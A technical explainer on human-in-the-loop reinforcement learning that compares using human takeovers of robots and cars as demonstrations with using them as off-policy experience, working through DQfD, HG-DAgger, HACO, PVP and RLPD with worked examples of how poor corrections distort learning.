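# Learning from human takeovers as demonstrations or as ordinary off-policy experience

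## What a human takeover leaves in the training data

In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a person watches an agent train, most often a robot or a self-driving car, and can take control at any moment. When the agent heads for trouble, the person steers for a while and then hands control back. This period of human control is called a takeover (many papers write "intervention"). It protects the hardware and adds actions to the training data that the agent might have needed a very long time to find by itself. Researchers disagree about what the learning algorithm should do with those actions. Some train the agent to copy them, as it would copy a demonstration. Others treat them like the agent's own actions and apply the same trial-and-error learning rule to both. Real operators make mistakes, and the two approaches go wrong in different ways when the corrections are bad. With a flawless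 operator, the choice would probably matter mostly for learning speed.

### One episode and its log

A robot arm has to push a memory card into its slot on a computer motherboard. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes training a real arm on this task with a system named HIL-SERL, but the following episode is invented. The arm starts well, drifts left, and is about to knock the card against a neighbouring component when the operator grabs a 3D mouse. For three steps, the motors follow the operator's movements instead of the agent's. Then the operator lets go and the agent finishes the job. The table uses the rewards from *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which are 10 for completing a task and −0.05 for every other step.

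| Step | State | Executed action | Reward | Next state | Who acted | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₁: card behind the slot | forward | −0.05 | s₂ | agent | 4.52 |
| 2 | s₂: card nearing the slot | forward and left | −0.05 | s₃ | agent | 5.08 |
| 3 | s₃: card left of the slot | left | −0.05 | s₄ | agent | 5.70 |
| 4 | s₄: card almost touching a component | up | −0.05 | s₅ | human | 6.39 |
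| 5 | s₅: card clear, still left | right | −0.05 | s₆ | human | 7.15 |
| 6 | s₆: card nearly above the slot | right | −0.05 | s₇ | human | 8.01 |
| 7 | s₇: card above the slot | down | −0.05 | s₈ | agent | 8.95 |
| 8 | s₈: card in the mouth of the slot | down | 10 | end | agent | 10.00 |

Each row is one transition: a state, the action the arm executed, the reward, the next state, and a flag for who acted. On a real arm, the state is camera images and the arm's readings of its own position, and an action is a small commanded movement of the gripper. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. The agent also proposed actions in rows 4 to 6, but these overridden actions never reached the motors, so their outcomes are unknown.

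The last column is the sum of the rewards from each row to the end of the episode, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. Here γ is 0.9, an arbitrary value that keeps the arithmetic simple. For row 7, the sum is −0.05 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.95.

In row 3, the return is 5.70 even though the agent was making its worst mistake, because a person rescued the episode. Reinforcement learning needs a quantity that specifies who acts afterwards. This is the Q-value, the expected discounted reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and then following a given policy π.

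$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s,\; a_0=a,\; \text{then } \pi\Big]$$

Under the agent's own policy, with no rescuer, the Q-value of the drift in row 3 could be far below 5.70.

The learner has to estimate Q-values from the log, and it usually does so by bootstrapping. It moves its estimate for a row towards the reward in that row plus its own discounted estimate for the next state:

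$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'), \qquad a' \text{ chosen by the agent's current policy in } s'$$

If the current estimate for the agent's next action in s₇ is 3, the target for row 6 is −0.05 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.65, although the logged return was 8.01. Row 8 ends the episode, so its target is 10, and over many updates the effect of that reward propagates to the estimates for earlier rows.

In HIL-SERL and similar systems, one neural network, the critic, estimates Q-values by reducing the squared gap between Q(s, a) and y. A second network, the actor, chooses the actions and is trained to favour those to which the critic assigns high values. Both networks train on batches drawn from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. The policy has usually changed between when a row is stored and when it is drawn, so the method has to learn about one policy from actions that another chose, which is called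 off-policy learning. This also allows it to use the human's rows, because *a* in the critic's update can come from anybody as long as a′ comes from the agent. In row 3, the next state is s₄, where the human acted, so the target depends on an estimate for the agent's own choice in s₄, and the log holds no result for that choice.

### Action, timing and outcome

A takeover conveys the action that the human chose, the moment at which the human judged control necessary, and what the environment then did.

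Plain imitation uses the human's action and ignores the outcome. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard imitation problem as one in which the learner has no reward function and learns only from pairs of states and demonstrated actions. An imitator would learn the same thing from rows 4 to 6 even if the card had snapped at step 8.

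Reinforcement learning uses the outcome of the human's action and treats that action like any other the arm executed. The reward and next state in row 5 raise or lower the estimate for "right" in s₅, and the critic's loss has no term for the flag, though many systems sample human rows more often. A method can also be designed entirely around the flag. *Training in Deployment* (2026), on robots that keep learning while at work, organises its supervision by who acted rather than by learned values.

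Both plain forms make little use of the timing of takeovers. This seems a waste, since an operator who lets the agent carry on is also judging its actions. *Learning from Interventions*, by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, presents a method that uses this timing. It treats the agent's actions as good enough for as long as the expert leaves it alone, and the last stretch before a takeover as bad. In the log above, row 1 would be good enough and rows 2 and 3 bad. Row 4 could count as both good and bad, because the human's action is worth copying but the state should be avoided, and the method allows for that. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) applies a similar idea to imitation, with more weight on the human's steps and less on the steps just before them.

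*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) makes the most radical use of timing. It replaces the task reward with −1 on the transition that led to the takeover and 0 on every other, then runs ordinary off-policy learning. Row 3 gets the −1. The method can work even if the human's actions are poor, as long as bad agent behaviour makes a takeover more likely. This is a weaker assumption than expert skill, but it still concerns how a person decides when to take over. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) treats the moment of correction as a threshold on the human's tolerance for error, so a nervous operator and a relaxed one would leave different logs of the same robot.

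### Imitation as the point of comparison

Behaviour cloning is the simplest imitation method, and amounts to supervised learning from states to actions. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, write it as a squared error over a dataset D of human state-action pairs:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,\big\lVert \pi_{\theta}(s)-a\big\rVert^{2}$$

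The errors of a policy trained to imitate the human compound, because one slip can take it into states that the human's own runs never contained, where it is likely to slip again. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show that a policy that errs with probability ε in the expert's states can incur up to T²ε more total loss than the expert over T steps, where the loss at each step is at most 1. With ε at 0.01 and T at 100, that bound allows for failure at every step. Some problems do show this quadratic growth.

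Their remedy, DAgger, runs the learner's policy, asks the expert for the right action in every state it visits, adds the answers to the dataset and trains again. The extra cost now grows as uTε (plus a constant), where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert finishes the task from there. So the gain depends on whether the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u may itself grow with T, and the advantage over behaviour cloning can vanish.

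People find DAgger's labelling hard. Mandlekar and colleagues calculate that a 30-second task at 20 commands a second requires 600 labels per run, each a guess at how the person would have moved. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) add in *HG-DAgger* that people steer using feedback, which they don't get when their commands don't move the car. HG-DAgger lets the expert take over whenever the learner enters an unsafe region and keep uninterrupted control until the car is safe and stable. It adds only the expert's recovery steps to an initial set of demonstrations. From the log above, it would keep three pairs, (s₄, up), (s₅, right) and (s₆, right), and discard the other five rows and all the rewards.

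Kelly and colleagues tested this on a driving task that involved weaving between parked cars on a two-lane road. All methods began with a policy cloned from 10,000 expert labels, then went through five training rounds with at most 2,000 new labels per round. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and behaviour cloning had one collision and six road departures. These counts are tiny, and Kelly and colleagues call the on-vehicle results a heuristic.

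They also used the timing of the takeovers, though not to train the policy. They trained several networks side by side, recorded how much the networks disagreed at each takeover, and used those records to set a risk threshold. In simulation, runs that began below the threshold had about one-twelfth as many collisions per metre as runs that began above it. The experts' decisions about when to step in evidently reflected real danger.

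Discarding the agent's rows has drawbacks. Spencer and colleagues object that HG-DAgger learns to recover from the edge of the road but never learns that the middle is better. Mandlekar and colleagues worry that without its own past actions in the dataset, the policy may change a lot between rounds and start making new mistakes. They therefore keep both sets and draw equal numbers of samples from each, so in the log above a human row would weigh five-thirds as much as an agent row. However, the policy then also imitates the drift in rows 2 and 3 to some degree.

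Corrections differ from full demonstrations in both their length and the states they cover. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) defines a demonstration as a human trajectory for an entire episode, and an intervention as one for only the part where the human thinks correction is necessary. A demonstration recorded in advance covers states that the human's own skill leads to. A correction starts in a state the agent's errors led to, where an imitator most needs examples and the human may have had the least practice. In that paper, four participants trained a simulated drone to land on a small platform. Demonstrations followed by corrections produced better landings than demonstrations alone for the same amount of human interaction, and needed 32% less data on average.

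### Five kinds of poor correction

Most of these methods assume that the human's actions are good. Newer work relies less on this assumption. For example, *ROVE* (2026), which studies humanoid robots that people steer remotely, treats takeovers as mixed in quality from the outset. Takeovers can be poor in several ways, which damage the data differently.

A correction is *consistently biased* if the human makes the same error every time. For example, an operator might always bring the card in with a slight tilt because the camera angle is misleading. An imitator learns the tilt, and more corrections only strengthen the error. Reinforcement learning can remove the tilt if the tilt lowers the reward and the agent at some point tries a straighter approach.

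*Inconsistent* corrections give different actions in the same state. Zhao and colleagues measured this in 20 human demonstrations of hanging up a decorative knot. Operators acted much alike when picking the knot up, but their actions varied more in states that required precision. A squared-error imitator averages these actions. This does no harm when the differences are small tremors, but if the operator goes round an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the average leads into the obstacle. Some inconsistency isn't the human's fault. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that people act on memory as well as the present state, and in Kelly and colleagues' set-up the expert has information that the learner's sensors lack. Two different actions may therefore both be right but look contradictory in the log. Tests of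 consistency would not detect a biased operator, who makes the same error each time.

A late correction may contain excellent actions and still teach a policy the wrong behavior. In the RLIF paper, Luo and colleagues describe a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. Braking is right by then, but a policy that copies it learns to make emergency stops instead of avoiding the emergency. Kelly and colleagues concede that HG-DAgger doesn't suit tasks where the human can't spot danger and react quickly.

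Some takeovers are unnecessary because the agent would have managed alone. These do the most harm to methods that treat the timing of a takeover as a signal, since such methods then penalise good behaviour. RLIF studies this by comparing simulated operators who step in at random with ones who usually step in when the agent's action has a lower value than their own by some margin. A takeover can also start for good reason and go on too long. In HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues warn against persistently giving long interventions that end in success, because the critic then overestimates values, especially early in training.

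The remaining kind *ends in a state the agent cannot handle*. Mandlekar and colleagues describe the human moving the arm to where the policy is likely to succeed and only then letting go, which assumes that the human knows where that is. If the operator in the example had released the card at an angle the agent had never met, the insertion might have failed at step 7, even though the three pairs in HG-DAgger's dataset could have looked good. With robot hands, the handover itself can cause problems. *ROVE* cites work in which a mismatch at takeover made the hand's pose jump abruptly and worsened performance afterwards. A critic would account for such a failure by assigning lower value to the human's last actions, which may have been fine for any more capable agent.

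When a person takes over, should the learner imitate the human's actions, or train on those transitions with the same reinforcement-learning update it uses for the agent's own? How does each choice fail when the corrections are biased, inconsistent, late, or unnecessary, or when they leave the agent in a state it cannot handle?

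## Adding an imitation term for human actions

A learner can use human takeovers as both demonstrations and off-policy experience by applying reinforcement learning to every transition and adding an imitation term to the loss wherever a human acted. This should give the agent the human's competence early in training while still letting it improve through reward. But the imitation term and the reward sometimes favour different actions, and then the outcome depends on a weight chosen before training.

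### The four losses of DQfD

The best-known hybrid loss comes from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik et al., 2017), which trained agents to play Atari games with a method called DQfD. An Atari agent chooses among 18 actions, so one network can estimate a Q-value for each. There is no separate actor, because the agent takes the action with the highest estimate (apart from 1% random choices). DQfD first trains this network only on a human's recorded games. Then the agent starts to play, and the network trains on a mixture of human and agent transitions.

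The one-step loss is the squared bootstrapping error:

$$J_{1}=\big(r_t+\gamma\,\bar Q(s_{t+1},a^{*})-Q(s_t,a_t)\big)^2,\qquad a^{*}=\arg\max_a Q(s_{t+1},a)$$

Q̄ is an older copy of the network, refreshed every 10,000 steps. The current network picks the next action and the older copy estimates its value, which reduces the overestimates that occur when one network does both.

A 10-step loss has the same squared form, but its target sums ten logged rewards before it bootstraps:

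$$y_{10}=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{9}r_{t+9}+\gamma^{10}\max_a Q(s_{t+10},a)$$

A reward near the end of a human's game therefore reaches much earlier states in a single update.

The imitation term is a margin loss. With a_H for the human's action,

$$J_E=\max_a\big[Q(s,a)+\ell(a_H,a)\big]-Q(s,a_H)$$

where ℓ is 0 for the human's own action and 0.8 for every other. Suppose the human moved right in s₅ of the motherboard episode, and the network values "right" at 6.5, "up" at 7.0 and everything else lower. The loss is 7.0 + 0.8 − 6.5 = 1.3. Training on this loss raises "right" and lowers "up" until "right" leads by 0.8, when the loss reaches zero. It makes no difference what either action earned.

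Finally, a penalty on the squared network weights limits overfitting, since the human recordings contain only 5,574 to 75,472 transitions per game. The total is

$$J=J_1+\lambda_1 J_{10}+\lambda_2 J_E+\lambda_3 J_{L2}$$

| Setting | Human transitions | Agent transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the 10-step loss, λ₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of the imitation term, λ₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Weight penalty, λ₃ | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
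| Margin | 0.8 | none |
| Constant added to sampling priority | 1 | 0.001 |
| Storage | permanent | new transitions overwrite the oldest |

DQfD draws each transition with probability proportional to its priority raised to the power 0.4. The priority is the size of the transition's last bootstrapping error plus a constant, which is larger for human transitions. If a human transition and an agent transition both have zero error, DQfD draws the human one about 16 times as often. If both errors are 0.5, it draws the human one only about 1.5 times as often. DQfD also shrinks the updates from frequently drawn transitions to offset the extra sampling, partly at first and fully by the end of training, so the sampling gives human data less influence than these ratios suggest.

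The effect of the margin of 0.8 and the weight of 1 depends on the size of the rewards. Hester and colleagues put the game scores on a logarithmic scale, so that 10 points become a reward of about 2.4. Using the same settings on a robot with rewards of a different size changes the balance between imitation and reward.

Hester and colleagues added the margin loss because human recordings cover so few actions. If the human always moved right in s₆, the log contains no example of "up" there. An untrained network might value "up" at 14, although no episode in this task can earn more than 10. The target for the previous step uses the highest value in s₆, which gives −0.05 + 0.9 × 14 = 12.55. The error then spreads to earlier steps, and no amount of training on the recording corrects it. The margin loss pushes the value of "up" below that of "right", so the target uses an action the human took.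 The Q-learning losses are still needed to make the values of successive states consistent, because the margin loss compares actions only within a state.

When Hester and colleagues removed the margin loss on two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert, the agent started with a much lower score and improved more slowly. Removing the 10-step loss hurt early scores nearly as much. The full method beat the best human recording in 14 of 42 games, so the margin loss doesn't permanently limit the agent to the human's level.

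### When the human data are takeovers

The original case for the margin is weaker with takeovers, because the agent acts during training and can try "up" in s₆ and find out that it isn't worth 14. But if the operator takes over every time the arm reaches s₆, the agent never gets to try "up", and the log will contain as little about that action as a recorded game does.

The 10-step target also differs between recorded games and takeovers. In a recorded game, all ten rewards follow from the human's play, but a takeover may last three steps, so the ten rewards come from a mixture of human and agent play. In the motherboard episode, the agent's drift in row 3 would receive a 10-step target of 5.70, which includes the rescue. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues note in *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance* that losses over several steps need data from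 the current policy to be accurate, and they use only the one-step loss.

Permanent storage makes more sense for a curated set of games than for every takeover in a training run, because an operator's clumsy first corrections would stay in the buffer along with the later, more practised ones. Takeovers also include the action the human overrode, which recorded games lack. The margin loss does not use this information. It lowers the value of whichever rival action has the highest value, whether or not the human objected to that action.

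In *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, Islam, Das and colleagues (2023) applied the DQfD loss to takeovers in a simulated airport, where five drones defend restricted airspace against an intruder. People corrected the course of an agent that had already learned the task, and a new agent then learned from 500 of these corrected demonstrations. The margin was again 0.8, 30% of each batch came from the demonstrations, and there was no pre-training. In the harder of two scenarios, the new agent won more than 80% of its games within 1,000 training episodes, while an agent without demonstrations needed several thousand. It also learned faster than agents given 500 full human demonstrations or 500 demonstrations by the trained agent alone, so the corrections helped.

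But Islam and colleagues used only demonstrations that ended in a win. People won about 64% of the time when they controlled the drones in this scenario, so the filter must have removed many poor decisions. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how well the loss works when corrections are bad.

Human data can also be collected one step at a time. In *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues, 2018), the agent requests an action from an expert when its uncertainty is high compared with recent steps, and the margin loss applies to the expert's action. The expert has to be good at the task but need not be optimal. The agents outperformed their experts on four tasks, although the loss treats each expert action as the best one available.

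### How the worse action can win

A small example shows what the margin loss does when the human is wrong. In some state there are two actions, and both end the episode immediately. The human's action is worth 0.6 and the other is worth 1.0. The human always picks the worse one. A share p of the samples from this state is human, and in the rest the agent takes the better action. Write Q_H and Q_B for the learned values and w for the imitation weight. With one squared error per sample and the margin still violated, the average loss is

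$$L=p\big[(Q_H-0.6)^2+w\,(Q_B+0.8-Q_H)\big]+(1-p)(Q_B-1)^2$$

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

$$2(Q_H-0.6)-w=0\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;Q_H=0.6+\frac{w}{2}$$

$$pw+2(1-p)(Q_B-1)=0\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;Q_B=1-\frac{pw}{2(1-p)}$$

When half the samples are human, the results are as follows.

| Imitation weight w | Learned value of the human's action (true value 0.6) | Learned value of the better action (true value 1.0) | The agent picks |
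|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | the better action |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | the better action |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | either |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | the human's action |
| 1.2 or more | 1.2 | 0.4 | the human's action |

At a weight of 1, the human's action leads by 0.6. This is less than 0.8, so the margin is still violated and the formulas apply. At weights of 1.2 or more, the lead is exactly 0.8, and increasing the weight has no effect.

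The human's action wins if Q_H > Q_B. Substituting the two solutions gives

$$\frac{w}{2}+\frac{pw}{2(1-p)}=\frac{w}{2(1-p)}>0.4$$

and for a general gap Δ between the true values,

$$w>2(1-p)\,\Delta$$

More data with the same mixture won't help, because these values minimise the loss even with unlimited data. Extra corrections make the problem worse because they raise p, which lowers the weight at which the agent learns the human's error. If the operator takes over nearly every time the agent reaches the state, p is close to 1 and almost any positive weight is enough to cause this. Takeovers tend to produce this pattern because operators step in repeatedly at the same difficult states.

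Making human samples rare gives only limited protection. The human's action is inflated by w/2 regardless of p, because the imitation term and the squared error that opposes it appear in the same samples. With a weight of 1 and a tenth of the samples human, the worse action still gets the higher value, 1.1 against 0.94.

The condition also shows why the reward scale matters. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, Q-values lie between 0 and 1, so Δ can't exceed 1. With half the samples human and a weight of 1, the policy chooses the human's action whenever Δ is below 1. If the reward for success is 100, the same weight would decide the choice only when the Q-values are nearly equal.

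Once the agent prefers the worse action, it also collects less evidence about the better one. Suppose half the samples come from the human, 40% from the agent repeating the human's action, and 10% from the agent trying the better action. At a weight of 1, the learned values are 0.72 for the human's action and −0.08 for the better one, even though every trial of the better action earned 1.0. The agent's own experience has brought the inflated value of the human's action closer to 0.6, but the better action is now greatly undervalued.

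The error spreads to earlier states through bootstrapping. Suppose one action in the previous state leads to this state with no reward, and γ is 0.9. With the values 1.1 and 0.5, the one-step target for that action is 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. An agent that then takes the human's action gets a return of only 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and even the best policy would get only 0.9. If another action in the previous state ends the episode with a reward of 0.95, the agent still chooses the route with a return of 0.54. This can happen even if no human ever acted in the previous state, so switching off the imitation term for the agent's transitions doesn't keep the distortion out of their targets.

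The full DQfD loss distorts the values less. In the state with two actions, the 10-step target is the same reward as the one-step target, so the squared error counts twice and the distortion halves. At a weight of 1, the human's action still has the higher value, at 0.85 against 0.75. For the previous state, the one-step target is then about 0.77. If the human acted next, the 10-step target is 0.54 because it uses the logged reward, and the estimate settles halfway between the two targets, at about 0.65.

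### A permanent compromise in continuous actions

A robot's movements vary continuously, so a network can't list a Q-value for each. The usual imitation term for an actor is a squared distance. In each human state, the actor looks for the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a)-w\,(a-a_H)^2$$

Goecks and colleagues use this kind of loss in a method called Cycle-of-Learning. The weights on the loss terms stay constant, and the human's takeovers go into a permanent expert buffer that supplies 25% of each batch.

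Near the best action a\*, the Q-value usually falls off roughly as a parabola, Q(s, a) = Q\* − c(a − a\*)², where c measures how costly an error is. Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives

$$a=\frac{c\,a^{*}+w\,a_H}{c+w}$$

Suppose the memory card should go in straight, but the operator always tilts it by 10 degrees. If w equals c, the trained robot will tilt it by 5 degrees. If w is a quarter of c, the robot will tilt it by 2 degrees. Neither a perfect critic nor longer training would remove the tilt, because the tilted action is the optimum of this objective. The tilt would disappear only if w fell to zero.

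The effect of a fixed weight varies across states. Where small errors sharply lower the Q-value, c is large and the robot stays close to the best action. Where the Q-value is nearly flat, the robot copies the human, which usually does little harm. Early in training, however, the critic may be flat only because it hasn't learned anything yet. Imitation then dominates by default, which is probably what a designer would want if the operator is competent.

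The actor's imitation term does less damage than DQfD's margin loss in one respect, because it doesn't directly push any Q-value up or down. The critic can still learn that the robot's 5-degree tilt earns less than a straight insertion, and this lower value propagates back to earlier states. The policy is worse than it could be, but the critic doesn't have to overestimate its value.

Experiments by Goecks and colleagues show why designers accept the compromise. They used recorded human demonstrations to train an agent to land a simulated spacecraft on a pad. The average reward over training was 262 with the imitation term and −106 without it. The version without it kept up for the first few hundred thousand steps, then deteriorated and collapsed several times. Each version was run only three times, and the runs without the term varied enormously. Behaviour cloning on the same demonstrations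 scored −49, so the constant imitation weight didn't limit the agent to what pure imitation could achieve.

In *ConRFT*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) use a similar loss to adapt large pre-trained models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They describe human demonstrations as limited, inconsistent and suboptimal, and they typically reduce the imitation weight once the robot starts practising under human supervision. They still keep the term, arguing that it makes exploration more stable and prevents sudden changes in the policy, which are dangerous when a robot is in contact with objects.

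ConRFT differs from the simple formula in two ways. It does not square the distance, so the pull towards the human's action is equally strong at any distance. For the parabola above, the policy copies the human exactly if the human's error is smaller than w/(2c), and otherwise settles at that distance from the best action. Its imitation term also covers the agent's own logged actions, so it slows any move away from past behaviour, including the agent's old mistakes.

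### HACO and PVP: labels in place of rewards

Some methods remove the task reward altogether and derive the critic's values from takeovers. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, did this for simulated cars with a method called HACO. At each step of a takeover, with a_A for the overridden action, the critic reduces

$$Q(s,a_A)-Q(s,a_H)$$

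The imitation term lowers the value of the agent's proposed action and raises the value of the human's action. A bootstrapping loss without a reward spreads these values to other states, and a bonus for varied actions encourages the agent to explore wherever the human allows it.

The scheme has an obvious loophole. Human actions have high values, so the agent can do well by provoking takeovers. HACO closes the loophole with a cost on the first step of each takeover:

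$$C=1-\frac{a_A\cdot a_H}{\lVert a_A\rVert\,\lVert a_H\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions. Each action combines steering with acceleration or braking. The cost is 0 if the actions point the same way and 2 if they are opposite. A second critic estimates the future sum of these costs, and the actor maximises the first critic's value minus the second's.

When Li and colleagues removed the cost, the agent drove straight for the edge of the road, since a human had always taken over during training. With a constant cost of 1 per takeover, the car learned to stay at the starting point. Both versions had a success rate of zero in tests, against 83% for HACO, but some of these comparisons use only a single run. Li and colleagues attribute the constant cost's failure to people often reacting late. By the time the human takes over, the agent may already be steering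 out of danger, and a constant cost penalises it for the right action. The cosine avoids this if the human and agent agree. However, it ignores the size of the actions, so an agent that brakes gently when the human brakes hard would incur no cost.

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, replaced this machinery with fixed labels. Their method, PVP, trains the critic to assign +1 to the human's action and −1 to the overridden action:

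$$J_{PV}=\big(Q(s,a_H)-1\big)^2+\big(Q(s,a_A)+1\big)^2$$

For all transitions, human and agent, it adds bootstrapping without a task reward:

$$J_{TD}=\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big)^2$$

Each batch contains equal numbers of human and agent transitions, so that the human's examples don't get lost as takeovers become rarer.

Expanding the squares in the label loss gives 2[Q(s, a_A) − Q(s, a_H)] + Q(s, a_H)² + Q(s, a_A)² + 2. The first term is twice HACO's loss, and the squared terms keep the values from growing without limit. When Peng and colleagues replaced the labels with the unbounded form in the CARLA driving simulator, the success rate fell from 73% to 27%. They report that without a bound, the agent quickly learned to copy the human's most extreme actions.

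Using +1 and −1 as rewards would leave only the +1 on human actions, because a reward needs a next state and the log has none for an overridden action. The agent could then collect the +1 by misbehaving until the human took control. Peng and colleagues tried this reward scheme, and the agent learned nothing useful.

PVP may not remove this incentive entirely. In the motherboard episode, "up" in s₄ gets the label +1. If the critic has fitted that label, the bootstrapping target for the agent's drift in row 3 is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The action that led to the takeover therefore gets a high value, while the −1 is assigned to the next action, which the agent only proposed. Once the agent has learned the recovery, reaching s₄ may be harmless, but the loss gives the critic no signal that avoiding s₄ would have been better.

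In the MetaDrive simulator, policies trained with PVP reached their destination in 86% of test drives, after people had controlled the car for about 14,600 of the 40,000 training steps. Without bootstrapping the success rate was 22%, so the spread of labels to other states matters. Adding the simulator's own reward to full PVP gave 76%, and Peng and colleagues suggest that this reward may not match what people want. Alternatively, the reward may have had few human mistakes to correct, since all the operators had driving licences, video-game experience and at least ten successful practice drives.

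A later version for real robots, in Peng, Liu and Zhou's *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025), adds a behaviour cloning term to the actor's loss. Human actions then influence training through both the critic's labels and direct imitation. The paper explicitly assumes that human actions are optimal.

### What the term assumes about the human

A margin loss treats the human's action as the best one in that state. In DQfD, the reward can outweigh this assumption if another action is enough better, relative to the weight on the loss. The squared-distance loss assumes that the best action is close to the human's. PVP has no reward to correct for bad demonstrations, so it requires the human's action to be desirable and the overridden action to be undesirable at every step of every takeover. Peng and colleagues list this among PVP's limitations and warn that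 poor human behaviour will damage learning. They also prove a bound on undesired actions that depends on the human's error rates, but it covers only training while the human is supervising, not the agent acting alone.

*Consistent bias* is the case that the two-action example describes. DQfD corrects a large bias and keeps a small one, a squared distance keeps a fixed fraction of the bias, and PVP keeps all of it. HACO's agents showed this kind of bias when driving. Human drivers usually rescued the car by slowing it down, which may have been right in each emergency, but the trained agents drove slowly as a general habit and yielded too often at junctions.

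Inconsistent corrections do less harm when actions are discrete. If the operator alternates between two ways round an obstacle, the margin loss raises and lowers the value of each equally often, so the reward decides between them, and the loss doesn't favour going straight ahead. PVP in effect averages labels of +1 for the human's choice and −1 for the overridden action. An action that is the human's choice in 70% of its labels and the overridden one in 30% therefore gets a value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 from the labels alone. With continuous actions, the squared distance favours the average of the two routes, as in behaviour cloning, and only a critic that has already learned about the obstacle can push the actor to one side. ConRFT reduces this problem with a policy that turns random noise into actions, so it can go left on one run and right on another.

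Late corrections mislead a hybrid learner much as they mislead a pure imitator, and inflated values make this worse. If the margin loss raises the value of the rescue, bootstrapping raises the value of the mistake that made the rescue necessary. In PVP, late corrections can also produce contradictory labels. If the agent has started to brake just as the human takes over and brakes equally hard, the same action gets both +1 and −1. The squared errors balance at 0, so a correct emergency stop gets only a middling value.

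Unnecessary takeovers do little harm with DQfD and the squared distance as long as the human's action is about as good as the agent's, because the agent only learns to copy one good action instead of another. They do more harm with PVP, because it gives a −1 to every overridden action, even one that would have worked well.

The remaining case is a takeover that ends in a state the agent cannot handle. In DQfD, the failure lowers the targets for the human's last action. If it reduces the reward enough, the Q-learning losses can outweigh the margin, provided that the agent has had the chance to try another action. PVP has no such correction. Even if the operator has to take over again in the next state, PVP assigns +1 to the new human action, and bootstrapping from the highest value in that state gives the bad handover a high value, as if it had succeeded. A weight that varies by state could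 in principle reduce imitation where the human does badly, but the learner would first have to identify those states.

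## Giving every transition the same update

Leaving out the imitation term can keep the agent from copying the operator's mistakes. Every transition then gets the same reinforcement-learning loss, and the critic learns to assign a human action a high value only if good results follow it. The operator no longer has to be skilled, but the agent doesn't benefit from a good correction until the critic learns to value it highly.

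### A target with no term for who acted

For a logged transition (s, a, r, s′), the uniform update reduces (Q(s, a) − y)², where the target y takes one of two forms:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\text{or}\qquad y=r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),\quad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')$$

The form with the maximum is the Q-learning target, used in DQfD, and the other is the actor-critic target. Neither includes the flag that records whether the human or the agent acted.

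The flag is unnecessary because a Q-value takes the action as given. A gripper that receives the command "right" moves the same way whether the command came from a 3D mouse or a neural network, so the reward and next state in a human's row are as informative about the environment as those in an agent's row. The human's habits determine which pairs of states and actions enter the log, but they don't change the correct value of any pair. Repeating a mistake doesn't make it look better, as it would with a margin loss, provided that the agent sometimes tries the alternative.

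This argument fails if the operator reacts to something missing from the state. Suppose the operator can see a loose cable that is outside the camera images, and moves right only when the cable is out of the way. Moving right then succeeds every time in the log. The agent can't see the cable, so it would move right even when the cable is in the way, and do worse than the critic predicts.

### RLPD and HIL-SERL step by step

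Much of this work builds on the RLPD algorithm, which Ball, Smith and colleagues presented in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) and designed for data collected before training starts. They wanted it to work with either a few expert demonstrations or many mediocre trajectories, without an imitation term.

RLPD keeps the earlier data in one buffer and the agent's new experience in another. After each action, it repeats these steps one or more times:

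1. RLPD draws half a batch from each buffer and merges the halves.
2. The actor proposes an action a′ in each next state.
3. RLPD picks a random subset Z of one or two critics from a group of ten. Slow-moving copies of these critics, written Q̄, supply the target, and the lower value counts:

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{i\in Z}\bar Q_i(s',a')$$

4. All ten critics move towards that target.

The actor then trains on the latest batch. With E critics, it maximises

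$$\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E}Q_i(s,\tilde a)-\alpha\log\pi(\tilde a\mid s),\qquad \tilde a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)$$

where the term with α encourages varied actions. The logged action does not appear in this objective, because ã comes from the actor itself. A human's action can influence the actor only by changing the critics.

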